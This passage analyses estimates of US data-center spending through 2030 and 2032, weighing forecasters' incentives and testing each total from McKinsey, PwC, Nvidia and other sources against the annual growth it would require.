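Several of these estimates draw on demand forecasts from utilities, which also gain from high figures because regulators let many of them earn a return on what they build. Hyperscalers may instead give low spending guidance, since investors worry about their spending and are unlikely to complain if a budget proves too high.

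These incentives are a reason to check the figures, but they don't show which ones are wrong. Nvidia's forecast for next year was well above analysts' estimates, and the company has since raised it. Cummins profits from data centers but still thought McKinsey's figure was high. Sceptics sometimes rely on sellers' numbers too. Reuters, for example, relied on Huang's high price to show that the world might run out of money.

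Incentives matter most in estimates for distant years, which nobody can check soon. Nvidia loses nothing if its projection of $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by 2030 turns out to be wrong, whereas people can check its forecast for next year within months.

### Testing the totals against growth

The totals are easier to judge as growth rates. The table shows how fast US data-center spending would have to grow each year after 2026 to reach each estimate. The growth rates are based on assumed spending of $300 billion in 2025 and $500 billion in 2026, which is near the middle of the $360 billion to $650 billion range for that year.

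| Estimate | Growth needed to match the total to 2030 | Growth needed to match the total to 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey (2025) | −2% a year | |
| PwC | 0% | 3% |
| Lee and Greenbaum | 9–18% | 9–15% |
| Dell'Oro | 32–41% | |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | 46% | 34% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October | 47% | 30% |

**Demand-based estimates to 2030 are very probably too low.** McKinsey's total would be right only if US spending stopped growing now. If spending instead grows by 35 percent in 2027, the total leaves only about $410 billion a year for 2028 to 2030, some 40 percent less than in 2027, which would require a severe slump within about a year. Even with a lower starting figure of $360 billion for 2026, the total allows growth of only about 14 percent a year, far below what the hyperscalers' plans suggest for 2027. PwC's total has the same problem.

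**Demand-based estimates to 2032 are probably too low, but this is less certain because the two extra years leave more time for a slump.** PwC's is the only one here that can be extended to 2032 from its own figures, and spending would have to grow just 3 percent a year to reach its total. If spending grows 35 percent in 2027, it would have to average about $525 billion a year from 2028 to 2032 to match that total. A crash like the one in telecoms, followed by a slow recovery, could bring the average down that far.

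Pipeline estimates to 2030 are more likely too high than too low. Reaching the pipeline total would require spending to grow 46 percent a year, to about $2.3 trillion in the United States in 2030. Such growth is possible, since hyperscalers' capex has recently grown faster. If the United States gets 50 to 60 percent of world spending, the projection from Nvidia, the main chip supplier, implies US spending of $1.5 trillion to $2.4 trillion. The pipeline total would therefore require spending near the top of Nvidia's range, and developers would have to open sites much more punctually than they have so far.

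**Pipeline estimates to 2032 also look high, though projects not yet proposed and replacement machines could make up some of the difference.** To reach Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion, US spending would have to climb to about $2.9 trillion in 2032. Raising that estimate by a third because earlier forecasts were too low makes it much less plausible. The total would be $13.7 trillion, and spending would have to grow by 44 percent a year to about $4.4 trillion in 2032, more than a tenth of US GDP. Raising McKinsey's $2.7 trillion by a third gives $3.6 trillion, which requires growth of only about 14 percent a year.

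Greenstein considers it plausible that companies will build only half of what the October version assumes, which would cost about $4.5 trillion through 2032. Spending would have to grow only about 6 percent a year after 2026 to reach that total. Spending is still rising so fast that a total that low would probably require a slump before the end of the decade.
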